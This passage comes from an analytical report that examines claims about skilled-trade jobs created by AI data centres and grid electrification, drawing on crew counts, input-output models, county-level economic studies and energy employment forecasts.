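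A fifth of the workers in the four main trades is about 376,000 people. OpenAI's letter describes a commitment to build 10 GW. Including power plants, that would take 110,500 worker-years at CSIS's rates, or about 143,000 if Abilene's rate is used for the data centres. Spread over five years, this is 22,000 to 29,000 full-time jobs. If OpenAI meant 376,000 people working throughout those five years, its figure is at least thirteen times the number needed for 10 GW.

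A more charitable reading is that 376,000 people would work on the projects at some point. Pipefitters, for example, leave once the pipes are installed, so a site that employs 5,000 people on average may hire many more over its life. Each person would then need to stay only about four or five months. But this would be a much weaker claim, because the work would take up only 1 to 2 percent of the four trades' working time over the five years.

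Two other factors may explain part of the gap. "Specialized" electricians could be a much smaller group than all electricians, so a fifth of them would be fewer people. OpenAI may also have counted construction beyond the 10 GW. In its other account of the analysis, OpenAI describes the fifth as what "the country" will need for data centres and energy infrastructure. In the letter, OpenAI urges the United States to add 100 GW of generating capacity a year, which alone would take 600,000 worker-years annually at CSIS's rate.

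Others have changed OpenAI's claim when repeating it. The contractors' association GBCA wrote that OpenAI needed about 20 percent more tradespeople than currently exist, although OpenAI's figure was a share of the existing workforce. The Washington Post's *The skilled trade shortage* (2026) says the company's expansion alone "will employ" 20 percent of the workforce. Until OpenAI publishes the calculation, its figure is better evidence that the company worries about finding workers than of how many it will hire. Lehane was also asking the government to help pay for training workers.

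### Building crews and permanent staff

Far fewer people work at a data centre after it opens. Company announcements often give both numbers together, and both tend to change.

| Campus | Power | Peak construction crew | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | more than 9,000 | about 300, or nearly 1,700 with a nearby expansion |
| Meta, Richland Parish, Louisiana | 5 GW | 7,500 expected | about 1,000 expected |
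| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | up to 2.8 GW of gas turbines | about 4,000 expected | up to 1,500 expected |

The builders of the Abilene data centre underestimated how many workers they would need. When the second phase began in 2025, Converge Digest reported an expected peak of 5,000 workers. That September, Oracle (2025) counted more than 6,400 on site every day, and the peak later passed 9,000.

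The estimates of Abilene's permanent staff differ even more. In January 2025 Gizmodo reported that the site would employ 57 people, but that was before the plans for six of its eight buildings. With the same number of staff per building, all eight would need about 230. The trade publication Construction Owners put the total at about 300. Oracle's figure of nearly 1,700 includes an expansion next door, which Microsoft has since taken over, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026).

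JLARC's rule of thumb is that a 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, which would mean about 800 at Abilene. Half are contract workers, including electricians, pipefitters and security guards. The other half are mostly managers, engineers, data technicians and maintenance staff.

Meta has expanded its plans for the Louisiana campus since announcing it. In *One Year In* (2025), Meta expected a peak of 5,000 construction workers by June 2026 and more than 500 permanent jobs. The state now expects 7,500 construction workers and about 1,000 permanent jobs, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. By JLARC's rule, a campus of nearly 10 million square feet would employ 2,000 people. The permanent jobs will take years to arrive. Red River Radio (2026) reported that the campus would open in 2030 and be complete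 in 2032, while the local station KPEL said full operation would come in 2036.

The Louisiana site is four times the size of Abilene, but its expected peak crew is smaller. A company can build a large campus with a modest crew by taking longer, so peak headcount is a bad measure of total work. Building Louisiana's 5 GW would take 25,000 worker-years at CSIS's rate and about 42,000 at Abilene's. A thousand permanent staff would need 25 to 42 years to work as many hours. Permanent jobs therefore provide more work over the life of a campus than a comparison with peak crews suggests, but they don't replace the jobs of the thousands of people who leave when building ends.

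In New Mexico, Project Jupiter's developers first predicted 2,000 construction workers and up to 750 permanent jobs, and Oracle then doubled both figures, the Albuquerque Journal reported. The construction crew numbered 2,105 on June 30, 2026, according to records that Searchlight New Mexico obtained. The prediction for permanent jobs is high for the industry and can't be checked until the site opens.

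If 50 GW of new data centres were staffed at the levels Meta and Construction Owners report, they would provide 10,000 to 12,500 permanent jobs, about as many as Goldman estimates AI removes in a month. Virginia's older and smaller data centres employ about 1.6 people per megawatt, including contractors. At that rate, 50 GW would provide 80,000 jobs. In either case, skilled tradespeople would hold only some of the jobs.

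Data centres also provide continuing work for people outside their permanent staff. Companies replace their servers about every five years and often change the power and cooling systems at the same time. In the *Goldrush* article, union officials in Atlanta and Albuquerque described members refitting the first buildings on a campus before crews had finished the last ones. This work could keep many electricians employed after a boom, but nobody has published a reliable figure for how much there is.

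### How models reach millions of jobs

The largest job totals come from input-output models, which use a table of what each industry buys from every other industry. When a data centre pays an electrical contractor, for example, the contractor buys cable, and the cable maker buys copper. Economists call the jobs at these suppliers "indirect". The electricians and factory workers also spend their wages in shops and restaurants, and the jobs this spending supports there are "induced".

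Each round of spending is smaller than the last, so the total is finite. If people and firms spend half of every dollar they receive on things the model counts, one dollar leads to $1 + $0.50 + $0.25 and so on, or $2 in total. If they spend 60 cents, the total is $2.50. The model then converts the spending in each industry into jobs, using that industry's average number of workers per dollar.

PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2026), a study for the industry's trade association, uses this method to estimate a total of 5.5 million jobs in 2024. About 1 million are in the data centre industry itself, 2.8 million come from its running costs, and 1.7 million come from capital spending, which includes construction and equipment. PwC describes all of these jobs as "supported" by the industry, not created by it.

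The 1 million direct jobs exclude construction because PwC leaves builders out of its definition of the industry. They include data processing and web hosting, and their average compensation is about $164,000 a year. Many are therefore probably office jobs of the kind that AI may replace, so comparing the 5.5 million with office losses puts office jobs on both sides of the comparison. The count also depends heavily on the definition. In the previous edition, *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2025), PwC counted 603,900 direct jobs for 2023. It now counts 1,004,780 for the same year because it includes data centre services at firms in other industries.

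JLARC commissioned a similar model for Virginia and reported each type of job separately. The construction phase accounted for 59,000 of the 74,000 jobs a year, but only 28,000 of those 59,000 jobs went to construction workers. Another 7,000 people made or installed computer equipment, and 24,000 worked for suppliers or for businesses where workers spent their pay. A George Mason University brief (2026) calls employment the most misused data centre statistic, but wrongly describes all 59,000 as people building data centres in well-paid trades.

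The figure of 28,000 workers also comes from the model. At Abilene's rate, that many workers could build about 3.4 GW of data centres in a year, but Virginia had only 1.5 GW under construction in 2024. Older designs may have needed more labour per megawatt. The model may also have treated spending on expensive electrical equipment as if it supported an average number of building jobs.

Totals for single projects vary just as widely. A Brazilian consultancy estimated that one 100 MW AI data centre would generate about 12,560 direct and indirect jobs during construction and 1,860 permanent ones, according to dos Santos Filho (2026), in *Data Centers*. A data centre company helped pay for that study. The permanent figure works out to 18.6 jobs per megawatt, about ninety times what Meta expects in Louisiana. OpenAI promised 44,000 jobs, 14,000 of them in construction, in its proposal for a 5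 GW campus in Texas, as Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported. Louisiana's estimate for Meta's campus is much lower, at 1,900 indirect jobs on top of the 1,000 permanent ones.

PwC acknowledges that its model assumes every industry always uses the same mix of inputs, jobs rise in proportion to spending, prices never change, and suppliers never run short of workers. The last assumption is the weakest in a boom where contractors complain that they can't find electricians. If a data centre hires an electrician away from a hospital project, the model counts this as a job supported, but the hospital project is delayed and total employment may not change, an effect economists call crowding out.

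The multiplier also applies to job losses. An office worker who loses a $100,000 salary stops buying lunches and delays a new kitchen, and an employer that closes an office stops paying its cleaners. A fair comparison would either apply a multiplier to both the construction gains and the office losses or leave it out of both. PwC finds that each direct job in the data centre industry supports 2.8 others, counting only the industry's running costs. By the same arithmetic, each data-processing job that AI removed would eliminate 2.8 others.

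## What data centres have done to local jobs and pay

Input-output models estimate how many jobs a data centre's spending supports, but not how many of those workers would have had jobs anyway. To find out, economists compare places that got data centres with similar places that didn't. Such studies typically find smaller gains than the models do, according to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026), a review of the research.

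### Sites that were already growing

Comparing counties with and without data centres gives the wrong answer, because developers need plenty of electricity, access to the long-distance fibre-optic network, suitable land and often water, and places with all of these tend to be large and prosperous. Bahar and Wright (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, studied 93 American counties that got their first large data centre between 2008 and 2024. From 2003 to 2007, before any of those openings, private employment in these counties grew by 13.6 percent on average, compared with 7.8 percent in counties that never got a large data centre.

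Some of the later difference between counties with and without data centres would probably have arisen anyway. Bahar and Wright first ran a standard regression, which assumes that both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, and data centres appeared to raise private employment by 15 percent and construction employment by 18 percent. When they instead matched each county with others that had a similar growth history, the estimates fell to about 4 and 11 percent.

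### Construction jobs that fade

In *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the problem by using only the part of data centre growth that they could predict from two older features of a county: its distance from the nearest junction on the long-distance fibre network, and its share of the country's urban college population in 1980. They used what economists call a shift-share design, multiplying the first feature by the growth of data centre revenue in China and the second by growth in the rest of the world outside the United States.

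Alvarez and colleagues first used these features alone to predict how much each county's data centre business would grow. They then tested whether counties with higher predicted growth gained more jobs. A local boom that attracted data centres shouldn't distort the result, because it plays no part in the prediction.

They repeated this for four periods, all starting in 1995.

| End year | Construction coefficient | Change in construction jobs per unit | Total employment coefficient |
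|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 0.600 | +82% | 0.022 |
| 2010 | 0.473 | +60% | 0.063 |
| 2015 | 0.052 | +5% | 0.014 (not significant) |
| 2020 | 0.071 | +7% | 0.039 |

The coefficients are on a logarithmic scale. An increase of one unit means a county's cumulative data centre revenue is about 2.7 times as high. No multiple exists for counties that started with no revenue, so Alvarez and colleagues used a similar scale that allows zeros for them.

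Counties that hosted a data centre had an average increase of about 2.5 units by 2020, since 7.6 percent of counties had hosted one during the period and the average increase across all counties was 0.19 units. At the 2020 coefficient, an increase of 2.5 units implies about 19 percent more construction jobs.

The same arithmetic for 2005 implies that construction employment in the average host county was nearly five times what it would otherwise have been. The small data centres of the time could not plausibly have had such a large effect. The underlying data also look unreliable, because construction employment in the average county appears to fall by about three-quarters between 1995 and 2020. This is probably because industry codes changed and recorded employment in some small counties drops to zero. Alvarez and colleagues warn that their figures for single industries are approximate.

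The timing of the construction effects is easier to believe than their size. Crews arrive to build a data centre and most leave when it opens, so the effects should be strongest early. Alvarez and colleagues again found stronger construction effects over shorter periods in a later revision, using a different method to predict growth.

The revision also addresses a weakness of the May version. Foreign growth in any given period is the same for every American county, so it can't explain why one county gained more jobs than another. The comparison therefore depends on distance to fibre and the 1980 college population, and places with many students or graduates in 1980 had many other reasons to add jobs after 1995. The revision instead uses access points to the network and terrain that made long fibre routes cheap to build. If this new measure only picked out places that were always going to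 grow, it would also predict how counties fared before the data centre expansion, but it doesn't systematically do so.

In the May version, the construction effect for 2020 also depends on comparing counties in different states. When Alvarez and colleagues compared only counties within the same state, the coefficient fell from 0.071 to 0.003, effectively zero, with a margin of error from a 6 percent loss to a 7 percent gain. The effect on data-processing jobs fell much less, from 0.294 to 0.246.

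These construction figures leave out most of the skilled trades. Alvarez and colleagues count firms that put up buildings, mainly general contractors and housebuilders, but not specialty trade contractors, which employ most electricians. A data centre could therefore create a lot of electrical work without changing their measure of construction.

Their pay results show more people earning wages, but no sign that the same job paid more. By 2020, one unit of data centre growth had raised the total wages that a county's residents reported on their tax returns by 5.9 percent, but the number of returns rose by the same percentage, so wages per return didn't change. Local employers' total payroll rose by only 1.7 percent, which wasn't statistically significant and was less than the increase in employment.

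### Built sites and cancelled ones

Bahar and Wright have since changed their method and now estimate smaller benefits. In a Brookings brief, *New evidence on data center employment effects*, they compare places where developers built data centres with places where developers announced one and then cancelled it. Developers chose both kinds of place, so both should have had suitable land, power and fibre, and similar growth prospects.

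The May version uses a synthetic control, which compares each host county with a weighted mix of other counties. For example, if a mix of 60 percent county A and 40 percent county B followed the same employment path as the host county before its data centre opened, that mix serves as the comparison. Any later gap in employment between the two counts as the effect of the data centre.

| | May 2026 version | Current version |
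|---|---|---|
| Data centres | about 770 | about 1,500 |
| Comparison | mixtures of counties with similar past growth | places with one of 52 cancelled projects |
| Jobs gained in a typical county | about 4,400 in the whole private sector | 100 to 200, in data processing and telecommunications |
| Average wages | up about 3 percent | unchanged |
| House prices | no clear change | up 2 to 5 percent |

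The drop is smaller than it looks because the two job figures cover different things. The closest match in the May version is a gain of about 500 jobs in the information sector, which includes data processing and telecommunications. The current estimate is between a fifth and two-fifths of that, and is consistent with the small permanent staff of most data centres.

The May version put the gain in construction jobs at 11 percent, or about 700 jobs in the median county, six years after the first data centre opened. The current brief gives no figure for construction, so the 100 to 200 jobs shouldn't be read as the number of builders a data centre employs.

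An editor's note in the brief attributes the new results to an expanded sample, but the change in comparison group probably matters too. A synthetic control can match a county's past growth, but it can't account for what developers know about the county's future. A developer may have chosen a county because it was about to get a new substation or because other employers were coming. The May method would count any extra growth that followed as an effect of the data centre. Comparing the county with a place that another developer had chosen should remove more of that growth from the estimate.

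Some of the May results already looked too large. Bahar and Wright put the on-site staff of a typical large campus at 50 to 200 people, so a gain of 4,400 jobs would require a lot of other hiring. Private employment rose by 5.8 percent in counties with one large data centre but only 2.5 percent in counties with several. If data centres caused the growth, counties with several should have grown more, although the same number of new jobs is a smaller percentage increase in a larger county. In a summary for *Site Selection* magazine, Bahar and Wright wrote that it was an "open question" how much of the growth in information jobs was due to data centres.

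The timing of the construction estimate is also a problem. Construction employment began to rise above the synthetic controls in the year a data centre opened, but crews must have been on site for a year or more before that. The controls are matched to employment in the years before opening, so they may hide the jobs from the first round of building. Bahar and Wright think the later gain persists because companies build campuses in phases, which is plausible because 47 of the 93 counties got more than one large data centre.

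They also checked whether host counties were merely taking jobs from their neighbours. Employment in adjoining counties rose slightly if it changed at all, and total employment across commuting areas rose by 1.7 percent. This is evidence against such a shift, but the comparison can't show whether electricians came from another state and left vacancies there.

The new comparison is better in principle, but 52 cancelled projects is a small sample, and developers don't cancel at random. Some projects lose their power supply and others meet local opposition, and either could coincide with unusually fast or slow local growth. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all donate to Brookings, though the revision does little to support the companies' case.

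The finding that wages didn't change is weak evidence about electricians' pay, because it concerns the average wage of all workers. If construction workers make up 5 percent of a county's workforce and their pay rises by 10 percent, the average wage rises by only about half a percent, which a study of this kind could easily miss.

The effects also depend on who owns the data centre. Campuses that cloud and AI companies built for their own use and buildings whose owners rent space to other firms both increased data-processing employment, but telecommunications employment rose only around the campuses. Bahar and Wright suggest that the large campuses need fibre connections and network operations centres nearby, while tenants in rented space may have no other local operations.

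### Net and gross jobs in Texas

In *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, the economist Michael Hicks reached a more pessimistic conclusion about Texas. He compared employment across the state's 254 counties before and after data centres opened, using quarterly figures up to the end of 2024. Each opening added about 195 jobs at firms that put up nonresidential buildings. But he found no statistically significant net gain in construction as a whole or in the information sector, and concluded that the net effect on employment was zero.

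Hicks's distinction between net and gross jobs matters because the same crew may pour concrete for houses, a utility and a data centre within three months, so jobs that appear new at one kind of builder can have moved from another. An input-output study cited by Hicks estimated 154 construction jobs a year at a single data centre site in Nebraska. That is close to the 195 in Texas, so the models may be about right on how many people work on a data centre.

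The conclusion of zero goes further than the evidence, which supports the 195 jobs better than the claim that other builders lost as many. Hicks's main method requires that counties with and without data centres were growing at similar rates beforehand. The data met this condition for nonresidential building but not for construction as a whole. Hicks also ran an event study, which tracked employment for two years before and after each opening, and again found no significant effect. But a few hundred jobs are hard to detect in a large Texas county, where construction employment can change by more than that for other reasons.

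In *The Local Economic Effects of Data Center Entry*, Yue and Zeng (2026) also compared counties before and after a data centre arrived. Alvarez and colleagues object that companies choose sites partly for their expected growth, so this method can count growth that would have happened without the data centre. They think this is one likely reason the two studies' estimates differ in size.

### Older data, larger sites

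These studies mostly describe data centres from before the AI boom. Alvarez and colleagues use data that end in 2020, while the data in Hicks and in Bahar and Wright end in 2024. Bahar and Wright say a typical large campus costs $500 million to $2 billion and draws 100 to 500 MW, but Meta is spending more than $50 billion on a 5 GW campus in Louisiana.

For ordinary sites, the estimates agree fairly well with the labour counts. At Abilene's rate of just over 8 worker-years per megawatt, a 100 MW data centre would employ a little over 400 people for two years. That is between Hicks's estimate of 195 jobs and the estimate of 700 in Bahar and Wright's May version. Meta's planned Louisiana campus is fifty times the size of a 100 MW site, so findings of a few hundred jobs per county can't be scaled up to it with any confidence.

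The studies' finding that local pay in the trades didn't rise is the least likely to apply to the largest sites. A few hundred extra workers make little difference to pay in a county with 100,000 jobs, but to hire a crew of 9,000 in a small city, contractors have to outbid other employers or bring people in from elsewhere. Local pay in the trades could rise as a result, and more work would be lost when the crews finish.

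Some evidence points in the other direction. Hicks found that Texas data centres from around 2013 to 2015 had larger employment effects than later ones. Hicks suggests that installation may have become more efficient, or that the newer sites hadn't been open long enough by 2024 for their full effects to show. The finding that construction jobs fade is more likely to hold for large sites, because a finished building needs few builders whatever its size.

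### Kansas City and Atlanta

In newer figures from the Associated General Contractors of America's *Fewer Than Half Of Metro Areas Add Construction Jobs* (2026), construction employment rose in 173 of 360 metropolitan areas between July 2025 and July 2026, fell in 127 and didn't change in 60. The figures don't show what caused these changes. The trade association's chief economist, Ken Simonson, called demand for workers "very unbalanced". Contractors on data centres, power projects and advanced factories couldn't find enough skilled people, while firms in most areas were stagnant or shrinking.

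The boom is easy to see in Kansas City, where construction gained 5,600 jobs in 2025, or 9 percent, the second-largest gain of any metropolitan area, according to Construction Citizen's *AGC's Data DIGest* (2026). Total employment in the area fell by about 3,600 over the same year, according to The Pitch's *Kansas City data centers and AI flip the script on job security*. Employment outside construction therefore fell by about 9,200.

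Professional and business services in Kansas City lost 6,700 jobs, so construction gained about five jobs for every six that this mostly white-collar sector lost. Nobody has shown that AI caused those losses, though the pattern resembles a local version of the offset. Some of the construction work also went to people from outside the area. At the peak, 1,200 visiting union electricians worked alongside the local union's own membership of about 3,700, making up about a quarter of the total. The Pitch quotes the union's business manager, Bo Moreno, as saying that all the local members already had work. Visitors are useful to a local union in a boom and can go home when it ends, but their jobs don't help Kansas City's laid-off office workers.

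Construction also grew quickly in Northern Virginia, long the country's main data centre market. The Arlington area and neighbouring Washington gained the most construction jobs of any metropolitan areas in the year to August 2025, according to the Associated General Contractors of America's *Minority Of Metro Areas Add Construction Jobs* (2025).

In the Atlanta area, by contrast, construction employment fell. At the end of June 2026, Georgia overtook Northern Virginia as the busiest place in the country for data centre construction (Hansen, *Data centers dominate Georgia construction, creating new labor pressures*, Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Yet the Atlanta area lost 3,700 construction jobs, or 3 percent, in the year to July. By October it had the largest twelve-month loss of any metropolitan area, according to the Associated General Contractors of America's *One-Half of Metro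 Areas Add Construction Jobs Over the Past 12 Months* (2026). It had already lost 3,800 construction jobs in the year to September 2025.

Part of the explanation may be that the association's figure covers only one division of metropolitan Atlanta. That division had 102,800 construction jobs in September 2025. The whole metropolitan area had 148,000, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *All Employees* (2026). The association's Atlanta figure therefore excludes crews at data centres in the rest of the area or elsewhere in Georgia.

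Weakness in other types of construction probably matters more. Hansen writes that the pandemic disrupted the office market and trade tensions unsettled the warehouse sector, leaving data centres as the mainstay of new construction. Atlanta would probably have lost more construction jobs without them. But electricians and pipefitters make up an unusually large share of the workers who build a data centre, so carpenters and drywall installers who used to fit out offices can't easily switch to that work. Atlanta can therefore have a shortage of electricians while total construction employment falls.

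Local construction employment can change quickly. In Baton Rouge, it fell 7 percent in the year to September 2025 and rose 27 percent in the year to July 2026, according to the Associated General Contractors of America. Meta's Louisiana campus can't directly account for the rebound because it is in the north of the state, well outside the Baton Rouge area. In an area with only about 50,000 construction jobs, a few large industrial projects starting or finishing can cause swings of this size, even without a data centre.

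## Electrification and the power grid

Power plants, power lines and electric heating employ many of the same trades as data centres. CSIS estimated that power plants would account for more than half of the labour needed for 50 GW of data centres. Counts of the trade jobs that AI creates therefore often include power work, although much of that work has causes other than AI.

One of those causes is electrification, which means replacing fuel with electricity in heating, transport and industry. It creates work at power plants, on the grid and in homes. Pipefitters and welders assemble the fuel and steam systems of gas plants, while installers bolt solar panels to frames and electricians connect them. Line workers string high-voltage lines, and electricians install transformers and circuit breakers at substations. In houses, heating technicians fit heat pumps, which warm a building with heat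 drawn from outdoors, and electricians add circuits for them and for car chargers.

The work in each house is small. If installing a home charger takes an electrician one eight-hour day, a million chargers take 4,000 worker-years, or about half a percent of the work American electricians do in a year. A heat pump takes longer, but it often replaces a furnace or air conditioner that a technician would eventually have replaced anyway, so only the hours beyond that ordinary replacement are new work.

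### Energy jobs worldwide

The broadest count comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that studies energy markets. Its *World Energy Employment 2025* (2025) puts the world's energy workforce at 76 million in 2024, up 2.2 percent in a year, while total employment grew by 1.3 percent. The 76 million includes 17.5 million people who make vehicles and 18.4 million who produce coal, oil and gas. The power sector has 22.6 million workers, of whom 8.5 million work on grids and storage.

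The IEA counts electricians, welders, pipefitters and solar installers as skilled trades workers. There were 18.9 million of these workers in 2024, a quarter of the energy workforce. Their number had grown by nearly 1.6 million since 2015, or less than 180,000 a year worldwide. The IEA expected growth in energy employment to slow to 1.3 percent in 2025, but power sector job growth to remain strong at 3.4 percent because of demand for electricians, line workers, engineers and technicians.

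Electricians, pipefitters and line workers are also among the hardest for energy employers to hire. In an IEA survey of more than 700 energy firms, unions and training bodies, more than half described critical hiring bottlenecks, according to *Energy employment has surged, but growing skills shortages threaten future momentum* (2025). Between 2015 and 2022, demand for technical workers across the economy grew by 16 percent, but the number of graduates from relevant vocational courses grew by only 9 percent.

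Wage data suggest a less severe shortage of workers, at least in wind and solar. Firms that can't find workers usually raise pay, but the IEA found that wages in renewables rose by only 0.8 percent in 2025, compared with 3.7 percent in oil and gas and 3.2 percent in nuclear power.

In advanced economies, 2.4 energy workers are nearing retirement for every one under 25. But the worldwide ratio for grid workers is 1.4, not far above the 1.2 for all workers. The IEA expects two-thirds of the energy industry's hires before 2035 to replace retiring workers, so most of the hiring would not add jobs.

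### American energy jobs and power construction

The United States had 8.4 million energy jobs in 2025, about 5 percent of all jobs, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *2026 United States Energy & Employment Report* (2026). That was about 86,000 fewer than a year earlier. The table shows the largest changes, as reported in MyChesCo's *U.S. Energy Jobs Fell 1% in 2025 as Grid Hiring Grew*. It leaves out some small groups, so the rows don't add up to the total.

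| Part of the energy industry | Change in jobs, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Electricity transmission and distribution | +17,900 |
| Natural gas transmission and distribution | +12,500 |
| Coal power | +2,800 |
| Nuclear power | +2,300 |
| Wind power | −2,700 |
| Solar power | −11,100 |
| Energy efficiency | −21,000 |
| Fuels | −28,000 |
| Vehicles and parts | −50,000 |
| All energy | −86,000 |

The department's press release announcing these results, *President Trump’s Energy Dominance Agenda is Delivering for American Energy Workers* (2026), lists only the parts of the industry that grew.

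The electricity grid added 17,900 jobs, which is good news for line workers, though the figure also includes engineers and office staff. That equals about seven weeks of office job losses at Goldman's rate of 11,000 a month. Energy efficiency, which includes much of the heating and cooling work in buildings, lost more jobs than the grid gained.

A lack of applicants may have limited grid hiring. In 2024, 59 percent of utilities had difficulty hiring line workers, according to EnergyNow (2026). Power Magazine's *Bridging the Gap* reports 89 percent for construction employers working on grids, pipelines and storage, but this counts any firm that reported at least some difficulty.

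Spending on power construction has grown faster than employment. It rose 6 percent in the year to April 2026, according to *Construction spending quietly stalls* (2026), a commentary by economists at the accounting firm KPMG. But construction input prices rose 6.4 percent over the same year, so most or all of the increase may reflect higher prices for copper, steel and diesel rather than more work. KPMG's *Power overtakes manufacturing* (2026) reports that investment in electric facilities overtook investment in factories in the second quarter for the first time since 2022, even after adjusting for inflation. This was partly because factory building fell steeply.

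### Where the 500,000 jobs come from

The most quoted forecast for the sector is a 2025 Goldman Sachs estimate that the United States will need about 510,000 more power workers by 2030. Goldman projected that the country would add 300 GW of generating capacity to meet growing electricity demand. It estimated that this expansion would require about 300,000 more workers to make, build and run the power plants and their equipment, and 207,000 more to connect the plants and carry their electricity.

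Both numbers are for additional jobs. Goldman also estimated that replacing people who retire would raise the hiring need in transmission and distribution from 207,000 to 386,000. Over six years, that is about 64,000 people a year, which explains why Goldman said the industry needs 65,000 apprentices a year. Goldman said it had only 45,000 in 2024. In the *Fortune* article *Goldman Sachs says America’s energy sector will need 500,000 more workers*, Burleigh (2026) described the 45,000 as new entrants, but Goldman called them active apprenticeships. If the figure includes people in their second and third years, the yearly supply is much smaller and the gap larger.

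*Goldman sees an AI bottleneck that can't be vibe-coded away* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Goldman expected a need for 760,000 more power and grid workers. Although the article is mostly about the United States, this figure probably covers the European Union too, since it is exactly the sum of the American 510,000 and Goldman's estimate of 250,000 for the European Union.

Job growth in the first year fell well short of the forecast. To gain 510,000 jobs in six years, the American power sector would have to add 85,000 a year. In 2025 the electricity grid gained 17,900 and power generation lost about 15,000, a net gain of about 3,000. The federal survey may define the industry differently from Goldman, and hiring could speed up as companies start work on plants they have already ordered. Still, Goldman's number is an estimate of the labour needed for a certain amount of building, and the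 jobs won't exist if companies can't find the workers or decide to build less.

### How much of the demand comes from AI

Goldman expected American electricity use to grow by 2.5 percent a year between 2023 and 2030, with data centres contributing 1 percentage point, or two-fifths of the growth. Lichtenberg reported that Goldman's investment-management arm expects data centres to need 72 GW of new capacity through 2030, about a quarter of the 300 GW. The two shares can both be right because data centres run day and night, while solar and wind farms seldom reach full output, so data centres account for a larger share of the added electricity use than of the added capacity. Some of the 300 GW will also replace old plants.

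These shares imply that data centres account for roughly 120,000 to 200,000 of the 510,000 jobs. AI is responsible for somewhat fewer, since data centres also store photographs and stream films. At 11,000 a month, AI would remove 120,000 to 200,000 office jobs in eleven to eighteen months.

The other 310,000 to 390,000 power jobs come from factories, electric vehicles, heating and the replacement of worn-out equipment. People who lose office jobs can apply for these too, so they matter for whether those people find work. But these jobs would exist without AI, so they shouldn't count toward the claim that AI creates as many jobs as it destroys.

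Data centres' share has probably grown since Goldman made its estimate. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025), a consultancy's compilation of forecasts by grid planners, shows electricity use rising by 5.7 percent a year for five years. If everything except data centres grew at the pace Goldman assumed, data centres would account for almost three-quarters of that growth. The planners also expect total use to rise faster than peak demand, as it would if the new customers ran all night. But their forecasts may be too high, because a developer can ask several utilities to supply the same project before choosing a site.

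NOTUS's *Energy Jobs Fell in Almost Every Sector Last Year* (2026) reports that Energy Department officials credited the growth in grid jobs to data centres, manufacturing, electric vehicles and heat pumps, without saying how much each contributed.

The war with Iran has added another cause, which is unrelated to AI. In *IEA*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, Evans (2026) reports that the IEA thinks the energy shock from the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz is speeding up electrification. Electric cars and heat pumps become better value when oil and gas are expensive or hard to get.

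### Labour per megawatt

Estimates of labour per megawatt disagree, most of all for the grid. At CSIS's rate of 6 worker-years per megawatt of generation, 300 GW would require 1.8 million worker-years, or 300,000 people working for six years. Goldman's figure for generation is also 300,000, but the match is partly coincidental, because Goldman counts only additional workers and includes those who make the equipment and run the plants.

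For transmission, CSIS's rate of 0.05 gives 15,000 worker-years, or 2,500 people working for six years, while Goldman's figure is 207,000 people. Goldman expects the country to spend about $302 billion on transmission between 2024 and 2030, or $43 billion a year. If only 2,500 people did that work, each would have to install more than $17 million worth of lines and equipment a year. CSIS's rate must either cover only the short lines that connect new plants or be far too low. Data centres and the grid upgrades they need could therefore employ many more line workers than CSIS's totals include.

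The amount of labour needed also depends on the type of power plant. Goldman Sachs estimates that renewable power takes over 2.5 times as much labour as fossil fuel power, counting manufacturing, construction and operation. If that ratio applies to each megawatt, a programme with 80 percent renewables and 20 percent gas would take about a quarter more labour than one split evenly between them. A megawatt of solar panels also produces less electricity over a year than a megawatt of gas turbines can, so supplying the same customers with solar takes more megawatts and therefore even more labour. Some of this labour is in factories, which may be abroad.

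Energy projects that employ more people don't always create more skilled trade work. Goldman's analysts think solar and wind builders will find workers more easily than grid companies because solar and wind work takes less training and is easier to automate. In construction-heavy industries such as renewables and batteries, up to 28 percent of workers are in elementary jobs such as carrying materials, according to the IEA. A transmission line employs fewer people than a large solar programme, but a larger share of them work in skilled trades.

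Solar farms also need very few people once they are running. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, the average solar site had 6.3 workers in 2025, compared with 16.8 at a wind site, 39.4 at a fossil fuel site and 192 at a nuclear site. These figures don't adjust for power output, and a nuclear plant produces far more than a typical solar farm, but they show how much of solar's labour comes before a farm starts operating.

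The country's private power plants employed 161,100 people in December 2025. The Energy Department, which also counts the people who build plants and make their parts, puts employment in power generation at 919,000. The two surveys aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is so large that most of the 919,000 jobs must depend on companies continuing to build plants.

### Policies that add or remove work

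In 2025 Congress withdrew renewable energy tax credits that were supposed to last about another decade, along with incentives for buying electric cars. E2, an environmental group with business members, counted 3.52 million clean energy jobs at the end of 2025, nearly 37,000 fewer than a year before (Spector, 2026, *US clean energy jobs fell in 2025 for the first time in years*). The industry had previously been adding about 100,000 jobs a year (Willis, 2026, *Trump policies prompt 37,000 lost clean energy jobs in US*).

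Willis's headline blames the president's policies, but the evidence for that is thin so far. Spector notes that clean energy lost jobs roughly in proportion to its size, with about 42 percent of energy jobs and 43 percent of the losses. Companies were also still installing clean energy at record rates. The cuts may do more damage later, because firms can finish projects already under way but cancel the ones planned next.

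Coal and nuclear power, which the administration supports, gained 5,100 jobs in 2025, too few to offset the 13,800 lost in solar and wind. Local rules may be adding work for the trades. Many areas now require data centres to supply their own power or pay for the strain they put on the grid, according to KPMG. A developer that has to build a gas plant next to its servers hires more pipefitters and electricians than one that connects to existing supply.

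In Europe, heating and insulation policy affects more workers than grid policy does. The IEA counts 3.3 million energy efficiency workers there, including those in heat pumps and building renovation, compared with 1.6 million in power generation and 1 million in grids and storage. Efficiency jobs fell by 1.5 percent across advanced economies in 2024, after some large economies cut incentives for upgrades. The same percentage fall in Europe would mean about 50,000 fewer jobs. Goldman's forecast of 250,000 additional power jobs in the European Union depends on solar and wind capacity growing by 11.4 percent a year.

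Over the longer term, policy could affect energy employment more than data centres do. The IEA expects the world to add 3.4 million to 4.6 million energy jobs by 2035 under governments' current policies. Reaching net-zero emissions by 2050 would require nearly 15 million.

### Steadier than data centres

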